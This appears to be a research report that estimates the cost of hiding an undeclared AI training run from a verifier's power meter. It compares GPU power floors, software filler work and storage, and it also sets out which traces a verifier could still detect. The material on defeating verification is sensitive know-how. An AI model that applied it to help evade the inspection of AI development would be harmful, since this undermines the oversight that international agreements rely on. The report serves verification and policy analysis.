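# What it costs to hide an AI training run by flattening its power draw

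## Why training power swings and how the cost of hiding it is counted

Large AI models train on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, inside data centers that can draw hundreds of megawatts. While the GPUs train one model together, their power use rises and falls in step, about once a second. Grid engineers treat this swing as a hazard to generators and transmission lines. It also interests people who work on agreements to limit AI development, because an outsider with a meter on the supply cable might recognize an undeclared training run. An operator hiding a run therefore has a reason to flatten the draw. Flattening means any measure that makes the metered power of a run steadier than the run's own demand. It takes energy, time or equipment, and how much it takes affects whether a power meter would deter anyone.

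### Computing and communicating in lockstep

Large runs use synchronous training, in which all the GPUs compute and then exchange results in lockstep. Each GPU computes the model's predictions on its own slice of a batch of training data, then works backward to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. These proposed changes, called gradients, differ between GPUs because the data differ, so the GPUs average them over the network and every copy of the model applies the same update. No GPU can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished the current one.

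In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) describe what this does to the electricity supply. While a GPU computes, it runs close to its thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power its maker rates it to draw. While it exchanges gradients, its draw can fall close to idle. The rate at which these two phases repeat is called the iteration cadence. In the production run that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the swing's energy lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Slower dips also occur, for instance when the run pauses to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can restart after a failure.

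When 10,000 servers fluctuate in lockstep, their total power fluctuates 10,000 times as much as one server's. If they fluctuated independently, their ups and downs would mostly cancel, and the total would fluctuate only about 100 times as much (the square root of 10,000). A 30 percent swing in every server is therefore a 30 percent swing for the whole site when the servers are synchronized, but only about 0.3 percent when they are independent. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes synchronized swings in a 150 MW data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs and traces them to communication that does not overlap with computation. Training software can overlap the two to some extent, which makes the dip in power shallower, but according to Choukse and colleagues most runs keep a substantial pause at the end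 of each iteration.

Training's power swings would not show on an electricity bill. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that training demand is flat by the hour or the day, with servers averaging 70 to 80 percent of their rated power for months. But one server's draw can move by thousands of watts within milliseconds, in time with all the others. To record these swings, a verifier (the outside party checking for a forbidden run) needs a facility meter that takes readings fast enough. A facility meter is a power meter, outside the operator's control, on the supply to a building or site. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that two readings a second were enough to pick out the cadence of an undisguised run.

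Inference, the running of finished models to answer requests, draws power in a different pattern. Serving software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step, so the work has no regular rhythm. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their review of the engineering literature, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, that inference load follows users' daily and weekly activity, with irregular bursts in between.

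### Why a cheater would want a flat trace

The difference between the two traces matters for international agreements that would limit large training runs but allow inference. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, consider how governments could check that known data centers are not carrying out training runs above an agreed size. The limit is on size because the amount of computation that goes into a model is sometimes a rough guide to the danger it poses, and is easier to measure. Countries would go on using the models they have but would stop making larger ones. One mechanism Scher and Thiergart favor is a cap on the data flowing between groups of chips, which would cripple large training runs but leave text inference efficient.

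Without such a cap, the same GPUs can do both training and inference. An operator could declare a site as an inference service and train on it, so the verifier would need evidence that doesn't rely on the operator's word. Kimpson and colleagues argue that this favors a power meter, because inspectors can clamp one around an input cable and guard it themselves. On-chip logs and network taps depend on hardware the operator controls, and interviews depend on the operator's staff. Scher and Thiergart were less hopeful. They thought it "likely difficult" to classify workloads from power use against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each workload looks like. The later simulations are more encouraging, but nobody has yet shown the method working at a real site whose operator was trying to defeat it.

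The cheater, the operator hiding a forbidden run, wants to remove the power swings that repeat every second from the meter readings. Flattening the power draw removes this clearest sign of training, but the readings may still look suspicious, because a perfectly flat line would not look much like a busy inference service.

Most of what engineers know about flattening comes from honest operators, who do it to satisfy their electricity utility, a looser target than hiding a run. A utility limits how fast a site's load may climb or fall, and how much of its fluctuation may lie in a band of frequencies that could set generators or power lines oscillating. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, at most 20 percent of the fluctuation's energy may lie between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second. A run could meet that limit and still have a faint, regular beat that a verifier could extract from hours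 of readings. In that respect, what honest operators spend on flattening is a lower bound on what a cheater would spend.

### Four kinds of cost

The most direct way to remove a dip is to burn power during it. The operator can set a power floor, a firmware setting that keeps an active GPU's draw from falling below a chosen share of TDP. Alternatively, the operator can run filler work, useless computation that keeps the chips busy while training pauses. Both methods use extra energy. If the filler doesn't interfere with the real work, training takes no longer than before.

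Flattening often slows a training run, for example when the operator holds the GPUs back with a power cap (an upper limit on draw) or a ramp limit (a limit on how fast power may rise or fall). The run then processes less data per hour, and this throughput cost is most naturally measured in machine time. A run that must process an amount of data *W* at a rate *R* takes a time *W/R*. If flattening takes away a share *x* of the rate, the time becomes *W*/((1 − *x*)*R*), which is 1/(1 − *x*) times as long. A loss of 5 percent therefore needs 1/0.95 = 1.053 times the machine time. At small losses the two percentages nearly agree, but a loss of 20 percent needs 25 percent more time, and a loss of 50 percent doubles it. A cheater in a hurry could add GPUs instead of days and would use about the same number of machine-days, provided that the larger cluster worked as efficiently.

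Batteries and capacitors are a third way to flatten the power draw. They charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while the GPUs compute, so the grid supplies close to the average power. The main cost is the storage hardware, which the operator buys once, plus modest energy losses from charging and discharging. The training run can proceed unchanged.

The last cost, the learning cost, is harder to notice. An operator can break up the rhythm by changing the training schedule, for example by varying how much work goes into each iteration. The GPUs may stay fully busy and process data at the usual rate, yet the model can learn less from each batch, so it needs more data and computation to reach the same quality. The learning cost multiplies with the throughput cost. If a disguise reduces throughput by a share *x* and requires a share *y* more computation, machine time grows by a factor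 of (1 + *y*)/(1 − *x*). With *x* at 5 percent and *y* at 10 percent, the factor is 1.158, or nearly 16 percent more machine time.

Honest operators face the same tradeoffs. Choukse and colleagues require any remedy for power swings to waste little energy and barely slow a run's throughput or its convergence, meaning the model's progress toward its final quality.

### An example run

Costs expressed as percentages are hard to compare across methods, so this report calculates them all for the same example run. The run lasts 90 days and repeats a cycle of exactly one second, drawing 100 MW for 70 percent of each cycle and 70 MW for the remaining 30 percent. Its average draw is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MW, and it uses about 197 GWh over 2,160 hours. A draw of 100 MW corresponds to some 55,000 GB200s at the ratio of power to GPUs at Meta's site, or to about 76,000 of the older H100s at Newkirk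 and colleagues' planning figure of 131 MW per 100,000 H100s.

The shape follows a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies how such loads would disturb regional grids. In the model, the compute phase takes 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, power drops by 30 percent on average in the communication phase, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second. Ko and Zhu drew these values from GPU profiling studies and public supercomputer records because operators had not published measurements from the newest sites. Kimpson and colleagues used the same values for their simulated data centers.

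Real dips can be a good deal deeper. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, a Stanford paper on smoothing power at the rack, describe an 80 percent fall on an H100 and a job of 50,000 GPUs that goes from 35 MW to 7 MW. Those 35 MW come to 700 W per GPU, the rating of the chip alone, so the figure leaves out the rest of the server. Newkirk and colleagues put the peak of an eight-GPU H100 server at 8.5 kW. On that basis the 50,000 GPUs sit in servers drawing 53 MW, and a fall of 28 MW is about half of that. Mughees and colleagues go further and describe whole facilities falling toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds. How deep the dip is makes a large difference to the energy needed to fill it:

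| Drop during communication | Average draw | Energy over 90 days | Extra power to fill every dip completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the example run) | 91 MW | 197 GWh | 9 MW (9.9% more) |
| 50% | 85 MW | 184 GWh | 15 MW (17.6% more) |
| 80% | 76 MW | 164 GWh | 24 MW (31.6% more) |

The example run is thus an easy one to hide, and its costs lean in the cheater's favor.

### What a megawatt costs

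We need two prices to convert these quantities into money. For electricity, the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives an average industrial price of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, or about $96 per MWh, up 7.3 percent in a year. Summer prices run high, and the monthly figures in Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price* average 8.8 cents over the twelve months to March 2026, so $96 slightly overstates the average price over a year. At $96 per MWh, the example run's electricity costs about $19 million. Cooling and other overheads, which the example leaves out, would add perhaps a seventh.

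Servers cost far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or $30 million per MW, goes on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else. The newest sites may cost more. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the server maker Foxconn of up to $47 billion per gigawatt in total.

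Hardware wears out and goes out of date, so using it for a while costs a share of its purchase price. In its model of a one-gigawatt data center, Epoch AI sets that share at 24 percent a year for servers and networking, which covers depreciation and the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. A five-year life and an interest rate a little above 6 percent give the same share. At that rate, one megawatt of servers costs $7.2 million a year, or about $19,700 a day. That is roughly eight and a half times the cost of the electricity to run them at full power for a day, which is about $2,300.

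That ratio depends on the assumptions, but not enough to overturn the conclusion. Plain depreciation over five years, with no return on capital, lowers it to about seven. An estimate in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* uses 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would lower it to five and a half. Epoch AI's full model, which includes buildings, staff and taxes, comes to $8.5 million per MW a year, including about $0.6 million for electricity, as implied by its inputs. Ardestani and colleagues, who run such a site, write that the costs of the data center and its accelerators "far exceed the utility bill".

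On the example run, the hardware costs about $2 million a day and the electricity about $0.2 million. Filling every dip completely for all 90 days would waste 19 GWh, worth about $1.9 million. Losing 1 percent of throughput would lengthen the run by a little under a day and add about $2.0 million in machine time and power. A method that wastes no energy but slows training by 1 percent is therefore no cheaper than filling every dip, and in tests of any flattening method the slowdown usually matters more than the electricity.

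## The GB200 power floor in Microsoft's tests

NVIDIA's GB200 GPU can fill its own power dips. Microsoft and NVIDIA developed this feature, called power smoothing, and described it with OpenAI in the August 2025 paper by Choukse and colleagues. The chip burns the extra power itself, so the training software doesn't need to be rewritten. In a summary on Microsoft's blog two months later, the paper's second author, Brijesh Warrier, called the effect on the AI workload negligible. If that is right, the main drawbacks for a cheater who uses the feature are the extra electricity use and wear on the chip.

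### What the settings control

An operator loads a set of values, called a profile, onto each GPU to control how its power draw can change. Developers can load the profile from inside the system, and a cloud provider can load it from outside. A cheater who owns the site could therefore turn the feature on without involving the people who write the training code.

The profile's ramp-up rate limits how fast a GPU's power may climb, in watts per second. This wastes little energy but lowers throughput, because the GPU does less work while its power climbs. During the run, the minimum power floor makes the GPU burn the difference as heat whenever training needs less power than the floor. Choukse and colleagues expect the floor to switch on and off with very little delay because it relies on the GPU's own hardware counters and power controller, so it can follow dips that last a fraction of a second.

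The two remaining settings cover pauses. The stop delay is how long a GPU stays at the floor after all real work has ceased, in case the work resumes. If it doesn't, the ramp-down rate limits how fast power falls to idle. Both use a little energy without doing any computation. Suppose the example run stops for one minute every hour, with a floor of 90 MW and an idle level of 20 MW. Staying at the floor wastes 70 MW for a minute, or 1.2 MWh, worth about $112. Over 90 days, the 2,160 pauses would cost about $240,000. A one-minute ramp from the floor to idle wastes half as much as a minute at the floor.

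### One measurement and one simulation

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200 hardware with a microbenchmark, a small artificial program that made power alternate between a high and a low level like a square wave. All the GPUs ran it at high utilization, with the floor at 65 percent of TDP. The recorded trace has a controlled climb, a steady phase, the stop delay and a controlled descent. The program ran unchanged until the stop delay, when it went idle. The test shows that the feature works on the actual chip, but Choukse and colleagues don't report how much extra energy it uses, and they note that a square wave doesn't represent the power swings of real training.

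They simulated a realistic load by feeding StratoSim, Microsoft's in-house power simulator, the power waveform of a production training run recorded on racks of the older H100. With the floor set at 90 percent of TDP, the simulated run used 10.5 percent more energy in total.

The 10.5 percent figure combines a measured waveform with a simulated floor, and the waveform comes from a chip that predates the feature. Replaying a recorded trace shows how much extra energy the floor would use, but not whether a live training job would have slowed down. The waveform also has a slower pattern than its one-second rhythm. Jensen and colleagues, who built a test trace from the same data, found its largest dips about 22 seconds apart. The 10.5 percent therefore applies to one run, and a run with shallower or shorter dips would need less extra energy.

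### What a floor costs in energy

A simple cycle is enough to see what drives the cost. Let a run draw its peak power for a share *r* of each cycle and a lower level *l* for the rest, with *l* measured as a fraction of the peak. Its average draw is *r* + (1 − *r*)*l*. A floor *m* that lies between *l* and the peak lifts only the low phase, from *l* to *m*, so it adds (1 − *r*)(*m* − *l*) to the average. The energy overhead is the added power divided by the original average:

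(1 − *r*)(*m* − *l*) / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*l*)

In the example run, *r* is 0.7 and *l* is 0.7. A floor at 0.9 adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the original average power of 0.91, an overhead of 6.6 percent. A floor at 65 percent, as in the hardware test, would add nothing because this run's draw never falls that low.

If the power dips to 30 percent of peak instead of 70, the floor adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to an average of 0.79, and the overhead rises to 22.8 percent. A deeper dip leaves a larger gap for the floor to fill, here three times as large. The undisguised run also uses less energy, so the same waste is a larger percentage of that energy. The table gives the cost of a 90 percent floor over 90 days, at the $96 per MWh used for the example run.

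| Draw during communication | Extra power, on average | Energy overhead | Extra energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of peak (the example run) | 6 MW | 6.6% | 13 GWh | $1.2 million |
| 50% of peak | 12 MW | 14.1% | 26 GWh | $2.5 million |
| 30% of peak | 18 MW | 22.8% | 39 GWh | $3.7 million |
| 20% of peak | 21 MW | 27.6% | 45 GWh | $4.4 million |

The length of the dip also matters, though less. For a dip to 70 percent, the overhead falls from 10.4 percent to 4.3 percent as compute's share of the cycle rises from 55 to 80 percent, the range Ko and Zhu used in their grid model.

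Several shapes of cycle could produce Microsoft's 10.5 percent overhead. A run could compute for 70 percent of the time and fall to 59 percent of its peak power for the rest. It could also compute for 87 percent of the time and fall to 20 percent, the depth that Jensen and colleagues give for an H100. For the example run, which uses 197 GWh, a 10.5 percent overhead is about 21 GWh, or $2.0 million.

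The formula assumes that all the power in a server rises and falls with the GPUs, but the processors, network switches and power supplies draw a good deal of power that varies less. Ardestani and colleagues found that GPUs typically account for more than 70 percent of the power of Meta's GB200 racks. If the GPU share is 70 percent and everything else holds steady, the example run changes slightly. Its 30 MW swing at the meter must then come entirely from GPUs that draw 70 MW at their peak, so they fall to 40 MW, or 57 percent of peak. A 90 percent floor would keep them at 63 MW. The extra power would average 6.9 MW instead of 6, the overhead would be 7.6 percent and the cost would be $1.4 million.

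The correction goes the other way when the known dip is that of the GPU and not that of the whole site. If *g* is the GPU share of peak power, and *l* and *m* are fractions of the GPU's own peak, the overhead becomes:

*g*(1 − *r*)(*m* − *l*) / (1 − *g*(1 − *r*)(1 − *l*))

For GPUs that fall to 30 percent of their peak power, with *g* at 0.7, the overhead is 14.8 percent instead of 22.8 percent, because the steady part of the server has no dips in power to fill. The real figure is probably between the two, because the rest of the server is not perfectly steady.

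NVIDIA defines the floor as a share of the chip's rated power (TDP), whereas the formula uses a share of the power the chip draws while computing. The two agree only if the GPUs compute at their full rating. Meta limited its GB200s, which are rated at 1,200 W, to 960 W and later 1,020 W because the last watts added little speed. For GPUs that run below their rating, a floor at a given share of TDP is a larger share of peak power and burns proportionally more power.

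Even with the deepest dip in the table, the floor adds only about 2 percent to the cost of the example run, which is nearly $200 million in hardware time and electricity. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* puts the energy bill for dummy workloads, which waste power in much the same way as a floor does, at tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt site. The estimates here agree with that figure, since ten copies of the example run going all year, each with a 90 percent floor, would waste about 526 GWh, worth $50 million.

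The floor's effect on training speed is uncertain. On the example run, a slowdown of 0.6 percent would cost as much as the electricity that the floor burns. Microsoft's blog summary describes the effect on the workload as negligible, but in the paper's comparison of methods, Choukse and colleagues rate the feature only "medium" on performance, the same as software filler and below rack-level storage. They give no percentage for the slowdown.

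### What the floor can't remove

The GB200's power floor can be set no higher than 90 percent of TDP, and Choukse and colleagues put the lowest available limit on short peaks at 110 percent. Each GPU's power can therefore still vary within a band of at least 20 percent of TDP. They conclude that the feature can't meet a utility limit that, for example, allows a 100 MW job to vary by no more than 10 MW. Peaks of 110 percent are plausible for other hardware too. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, warns that in the worst cases AI systems can exceed their power specification by more than 10 percent.

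A facility meter would record less than the full band. Ardestani and colleagues found that the peaks of different GPUs and racks are milliseconds apart even in synchronous training, so brief overshoots partly cancel across a site, and a meter that takes two readings a second would blur most of the rest. The step between the floor and the compute phase would cancel and blur less, because it lasts hundreds of milliseconds and happens across the whole site at once.

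In the example run, a 90 percent floor costs the cheater $1.2 million and turns a swing between 100 and 70 MW into one between 100 and 90 MW. The swing is a third as high but still comes once a second, nearly 7.8 million times in 90 days. A verifier could line up successive cycles and average them. Over an hour's 3,600 cycles, this would shrink random variation by a factor of 60, the square root of 3,600, while a perfectly regular beat would keep its height. Real cadences drift, which makes the averaging less effective, but a 10 MW swing in a 100 MW load is a large signal to start from.

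Closing the gap takes a second method. Choukse and colleagues suggest adding software filler like Microsoft's Firefly where a utility sets tight limits, and they favor rack-level storage for the steady swings. A power cap would also lower the top of the band but reduce throughput.

### How long the circuit lasts

According to the manual for NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool, the power smoothing circuitry that produces the floor degrades with use, and the tool reports the circuitry's remaining life as a percentage. Choukse and colleagues mention the same lifetime counter on the GB200 and say the rate of wear depends on how often the feature runs and how much extra energy it burns. They consider the expected life "reasonable" against the usual five years of a GPU, but they give no number and add that real training jobs over the coming years will give a better picture.

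Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters, is less optimistic. In *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, it puts the service life of the built-in smoothing in some newer NVIDIA racks at "one to two years, depending on usage" and says the feature is not a long-term solution.

Oracle and Microsoft may not mean the same component, because Oracle refers to racks and names no part. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes two pieces of smoothing hardware in the racks of the GB300, the GB200's successor. One is a power burner in the GPU, and the other is a bank of electrolytic capacitors in the power supplies, which NVIDIA also plans to offer for GB200 racks. Oracle more likely means the burner, because it describes a life that depends on usage and NVIDIA provides a usage counter for the burner. But electrolytic capacitors also age, so Oracle could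 mean those.

Even if they mean the same circuit, the two assessments may be compatible. Choukse and colleagues don't claim that it lasts five years, and an operator who uses it constantly will wear it out sooner than one who needs it only when jobs start and stop. Each company also has a stake in its answer, since Microsoft and NVIDIA were describing their own feature and Oracle was introducing a competing software method.

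Field data would resolve the question, but no operator appears to have published readings from the counter. Choukse and colleagues last revised their paper on August 21, 2025, a day after its release. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns other equipment. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reported that rapid power swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems fail or wear out much earlier than their owners expected, so an operator who leaves the swings alone also pays for wear. Meta, which has 83,000 GB200s, might have been a source of counter readings, but Ardestani and colleagues describe it using software filler to manage its power swings.

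An operator hiding a training run would probably wear out the burner circuit faster than an honest one. NVIDIA's manual now describes a separate floor for periods when the GPU is busy, with the main floor taking over once a moving average of power has fallen far enough. This can reserve the circuit for pauses longer than those in ordinary iterations. Hiding the one-second rhythm requires the circuit in every cycle, so Oracle's shorter estimate may be the better guide for a hidden run.

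Even if power smoothing wears out after one to two years, as that estimate suggests, the same GPUs could hide four to eight 90-day runs first. NVIDIA says the wear affects the circuitry behind power smoothing, not the parts of the chip that do the computing. If the rest of the GPU keeps working, the cheater can go on using it and hide later runs with software filler.

The cost would be serious only if the GPUs became worthless once the circuit failed. The example run uses about $3 billion of computing hardware. If that cost is spread evenly over five years, 90 days comes to $148 million. Over two years it would come to $370 million, and over one year $740 million, either of which would more than double the price of the run. Neither company suggests that GPUs fail in this way, but because the gap is so large, counter readings from a working cluster would be more useful for finding the floor's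 true cost than a better estimate of the electricity.

Those readings could also be useful to a verifier. A GPU that had spent months filling dips would have a noticeably lower percentage than one that had never used the feature, and an operator who had declared the site an inference service might have to explain why. This would be weak evidence by itself, because honest training sites wear the circuit down too and GPUs can move between sites. The reading would also come from the operator's own hardware.

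## Filler work at Microsoft, Meta and Oracle

Filler work is a software version of the GB200's power floor. It works on older GPUs that have no power floor, and it doesn't wear out the floor's circuitry. Microsoft reports that its version slowed training by less than 5 percent, and Meta reports less than 3 percent for its own. Oracle calls the slowdown from its version minimal but gives no figure.

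### How filler takes turns with training

All three companies run a second program alongside the training job on each GPU. When training pauses, this program multiplies matrices, which draws a lot of power, and discards the results. It has to stop quickly when training needs the GPU again, and it can stop at any moment because its results aren't needed.

In principle, the second program could do useful work. Choukse and colleagues considered this for Microsoft but noted that the GPU would have to save and reload the useful job's state around every pause, which would delay the smoothing and slow the training run. In the example run, this saving and reloading would happen nearly 7.8 million times.

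Filler can run on a different GPU from the one whose power has dropped. Jensen and colleagues wrote a simple filler program as a baseline for their rack-level system and ran it on two GPUs. When one GPU saved a checkpoint and its power fell, the other used extra power to keep the total near its normal level. The program covered the start of the run and the checkpoints, but not the dips a cheater most needs to hide, those in ordinary iterations.

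The most obvious cost of filler is electricity. The extra energy follows the same formula as for the power floor, and Choukse and colleagues describe the two methods' energy overheads as similar, so the 10.5 percent they simulated for the floor is a fair estimate for filler on the same run.

The remaining problems come from running the filler on the same machine as the training job. The filler occupies some of the GPU's memory and arithmetic units. Software on the server's CPUs may have to monitor the GPU constantly, which leaves fewer CPU cores for training. If the filler crashes, it can crash the training job too. The filler also needs a moment to detect that training has resumed, and the two programs compete until the filler stops.

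This last delay can slow a large run far more than a small test, because every GPU waits for the slowest one. Suppose each GPU has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping its filler 50 milliseconds late in each iteration. A test on eight GPUs would be delayed in about one iteration in 1,250, too rarely to notice. Among the roughly 55,000 GB200s of the example run, at least one would be late in more than 99 percent of iterations. Nearly every one-second iteration would then take 50 milliseconds longer, and the run would lose almost 5 percent of its throughput.

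### Microsoft's Firefly

Microsoft's filler program, Firefly, measures how busy the GPU is to determine when to run the filler. Choukse and colleagues rejected a design in which the training software would start the filler whenever it began to exchange gradients, because power falls when several computing tasks have ended, and that moment doesn't reliably coincide with the start of communication.

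Smoothing a swing that repeats 20 times a second means injecting filler every 50 milliseconds, but NVIDIA's reliable power and activity readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds, so Firefly processes faster readings every millisecond. Choukse and colleagues write that this used a considerable number of CPU cores and much of the capacity of the link between CPUs and GPUs. They expect the burden to matter more as training jobs rely more on CPUs.

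The GPU's counters can't separate the filler's activity from the training job's, so the filler must pause at intervals to let Firefly check whether training has resumed. This slows training somewhat. Microsoft reduced the slowdown to less than 5 percent by using NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run on one GPU at once. Choukse and colleagues don't say which model they trained or how many GPUs they used, so it is unclear whether the figure would hold for tens of thousands of GPUs.

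Firefly could raise a GPU's power draw to 100 percent of TDP, so a cheater could use it to remove the 10 MW step that the GB200's power floor leaves in the example run.

The Multi-Process Service also lets a fault in one program spread to the other. Choukse and colleagues rate the reliability of software filler as medium and that of the GB200's floor as high, but they publish no crash rate. If a crash delayed the example run by half an hour, it would waste about $45,000 of machine time and electricity. Crashes would have to happen every two days to waste as much as a 1 percent slowdown.

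Cloud companies would also need their customers' cooperation, because customers usually control the GPUs directly. The filler may need retuning when the training job changes, in the words of Choukse and colleagues "to ensure that the primary power patterns are well hidden", meaning hidden from the grid. A cheater who owns the site and runs the training job has no customer to persuade, but would still have to retune the filler. That probably means involving people who know the training code, which the GB200's power floor doesn't require.

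### Meta's dummy-work switch and its successor

Meta described the problem in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Meta says that tens of thousands of GPUs could change their power use together when they waited for a checkpoint or for one another, or when a job started or stopped. The data center's draw could then jump by tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid". SemiAnalysis puts the cluster at 24,000 H100s with 30 MW of computing equipment, so a swing of tens of megawatts would mean that a large part of the cluster had stopped at once.

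According to SemiAnalysis, engineers responded by adding a switch to PyTorch, the software framework that Meta and many others use to write their training code. The switch, "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1", made the GPUs do dummy work to smooth out the power draw. SemiAnalysis doesn't report how much the dummy work slowed training.

For its GB200 cluster, Meta chose a filler that runs all the time and yields when it interferes with training. Meta had also considered starting the filler only when training paused. Ardestani and colleagues found that having the training software trigger it would require substantial changes to PyTorch. The site's monitoring was too slow to trigger it from power readings.

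The filler measures how long its own instructions take. If they take longer than a preset limit, training is probably using the same block of arithmetic units, so the filler stops using that block. It uses only data held in the registers, the small stores inside the arithmetic units, so it takes no space in the GPU's cache or main memory. Engineers turn it on with a single setting, without rewriting the training code.

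Ardestani and colleagues report an effect on application performance of less than 3 percent. Meta gained about that much by raising its GPUs' power limit from 960 to 1,020 W. They also show the smoother running on a region-scale training cluster, which is the best evidence that filler works at the scale a cheater would need. They don't say whether they measured the 3 percent on that cluster or in a smaller test.

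The paper also reports that the filler can put a load of 800 W on one GB200. If all 83,000 GPUs ran the filler at full strength at once, they would draw about 66 MW, or 44 percent of the site's 150 MW. The average power that smoothing adds is much lower, because the filler's load drops while the GPUs compute for training.

The 800 W filler level also suggests a limit on how flat the trace can be. If training draws the full 1,020 W while it computes and the filler holds the GPU at 800 W during the dips, a step of 220 W per GPU remains, or 12 MW across the 55,000 GPUs of the example run. The real step is probably smaller, since communication uses some power and the GPUs may not draw their full limit throughout the compute phase. Ardestani and colleagues report that the smoother completely removed the training pulses on the region-scale cluster. But the power readings from Meta's racks are one-second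 averages, which would blur pulses that repeat every second, so the result would be less impressive if the trace came from those readings.

### Oracle's heartbeat

Oracle uses the same NVIDIA service as Firefly to share the GPU but detects the pauses differently. Its software keeps sending the GPU a task that does almost nothing and times how long it takes. On a busy GPU, the task waits behind other work and finishes later. Oracle calls this signal a heartbeat. An unusually long delay indicates that the filler is colliding with training, so the filler doesn't need to pause to check, as Firefly's does.

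Oracle estimates that its software reacts within about 5 milliseconds when training pauses or resumes. The software needs a dedicated, high-priority processor thread for every GPU and must be calibrated for each type of machine. Because the heartbeat measures how busy a GPU is, not how much power it draws, Oracle still checks the result against slower power readings.

Oracle publishes no measured slowdown, but it describes the effect on training speed as negligible and the loss of performance as minimal. Its power trace comes from a synthetic workload. It says it could validate the software against real training jobs but doesn't name any. It also writes that even a 5 percent slowdown can be too expensive on a run that lasts hundreds of days, so it was presumably aiming for less.

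If training lost the full 5-millisecond reaction time at the end of every dip, the example run would slow down by about 0.5 percent, which would cost about $1 million. This rough estimate leaves out late GPUs and any competition for the processors, so the real cost could well be higher.

### Electricity against lost time

Filling every dip in the example run costs $1.9 million in electricity. A 3 percent slowdown adds 2.8 days to the run, and a 5 percent slowdown adds 4.7 days. The cheater must also pay for the servers and electricity on those extra days, with the site drawing a steady 100 MW.

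| Cost of filler on the example run | No slowdown | 3% slowdown | 5% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity to fill the dips for 90 days | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Servers on the extra days | none | $5.5 million | $9.3 million |
| Electricity on the extra days | none | $0.6 million | $1.1 million |
| Total | $1.9 million | $8.0 million | $12.3 million |

A 3 percent slowdown costs $6.1 million and a 5 percent slowdown costs $10.4 million, roughly three and six times as much as the electricity that fills the dips. The total is about 4 percent of the undisguised run's cost with the 3 percent slowdown and 6 percent with the 5 percent slowdown. A cheater who had to finish within 90 days would need about 1,700 more GB200s to make up for a 3 percent slowdown, or 2,900 for 5 percent.

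Microsoft and Meta give upper limits, so the true slowdowns could be smaller. The slowdown and the electricity cost the same amount when the slowdown is about 0.9 percent. If Meta's filler slows training by only half a percent, electricity is the larger cost, and hiding the example run costs about $3 million in total.

Deeper dips also make filler more expensive relative to a slowdown. If power fell by 80 percent during communication, filling the dips would cost $5.0 million, still less than a 3 percent slowdown. With electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the cost of filler would rise to $7.8 million, more than a 3 percent slowdown at $6.5 million but less than a 5 percent slowdown at $11 million.

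### Checking the analysts' figure for a gigawatt site

SemiAnalysis didn't show the calculation behind its June 2025 figure of tens of millions of dollars a year, but the inputs are available elsewhere. At the midpoint of Newkirk and colleagues' range for training servers, a site with one gigawatt of servers would draw about 750 MW. The 10.5 percent overhead from Microsoft's simulation would add 79 MW, or 690 GWh a year, which would cost $66 million at $96 per MWh. Industrial electricity was about 7 percent cheaper in the summer of 2025, which would lower the cost to $62 million.

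The claim therefore holds for a typical run, though it depends on how deep the dips are. Completely filling the dips in a gigawatt version of the example run would cost $76 million a year. If power fell by 80 percent during communication, the cost would be about $200 million a year.

SemiAnalysis counted only the cost of energy. A gigawatt of servers costs about $7.2 billion a year at the rate used for the example run, so losing 3 percent of its throughput wastes about $216 million of machine time a year. This is a good reason for an honest operator to buy batteries, and also for a cheater who expects to hide more than one run.

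### Satisfying a utility and deceiving a verifier

Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all designed their filler to protect the grid and their own electrical equipment. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta aimed to reduce the power swings to a safe level with as little slowdown as possible. None of them tested whether someone with a good meter could still recognize the training run or measured what it would cost to prevent that.

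Even a fast filler leaves a trace. With a 5-millisecond delay, the example run's power would fall by 30 MW for 5 milliseconds at the start of every dip. Averaged over half a second, this is a drop of only 0.3 MW in a 100 MW load, but it would recur every second. If random variation between readings were 5 MW, averaging an hour's cycles would reduce that variation to less than 0.1 MW, or somewhat more if the timing of the dips drifted. A cheater could try to shorten the delay, but a faster filler needs more monitoring and may interfere with training more often.

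A cheater would also have to keep the filler working for the whole 90 days. A utility may respond to a breach of its limits with a fine or an order to cut power, but a verifier who records even an hour of unfiltered training can keep the recording as evidence. Any restart, software update or crash of the filler could give the verifier that recording.

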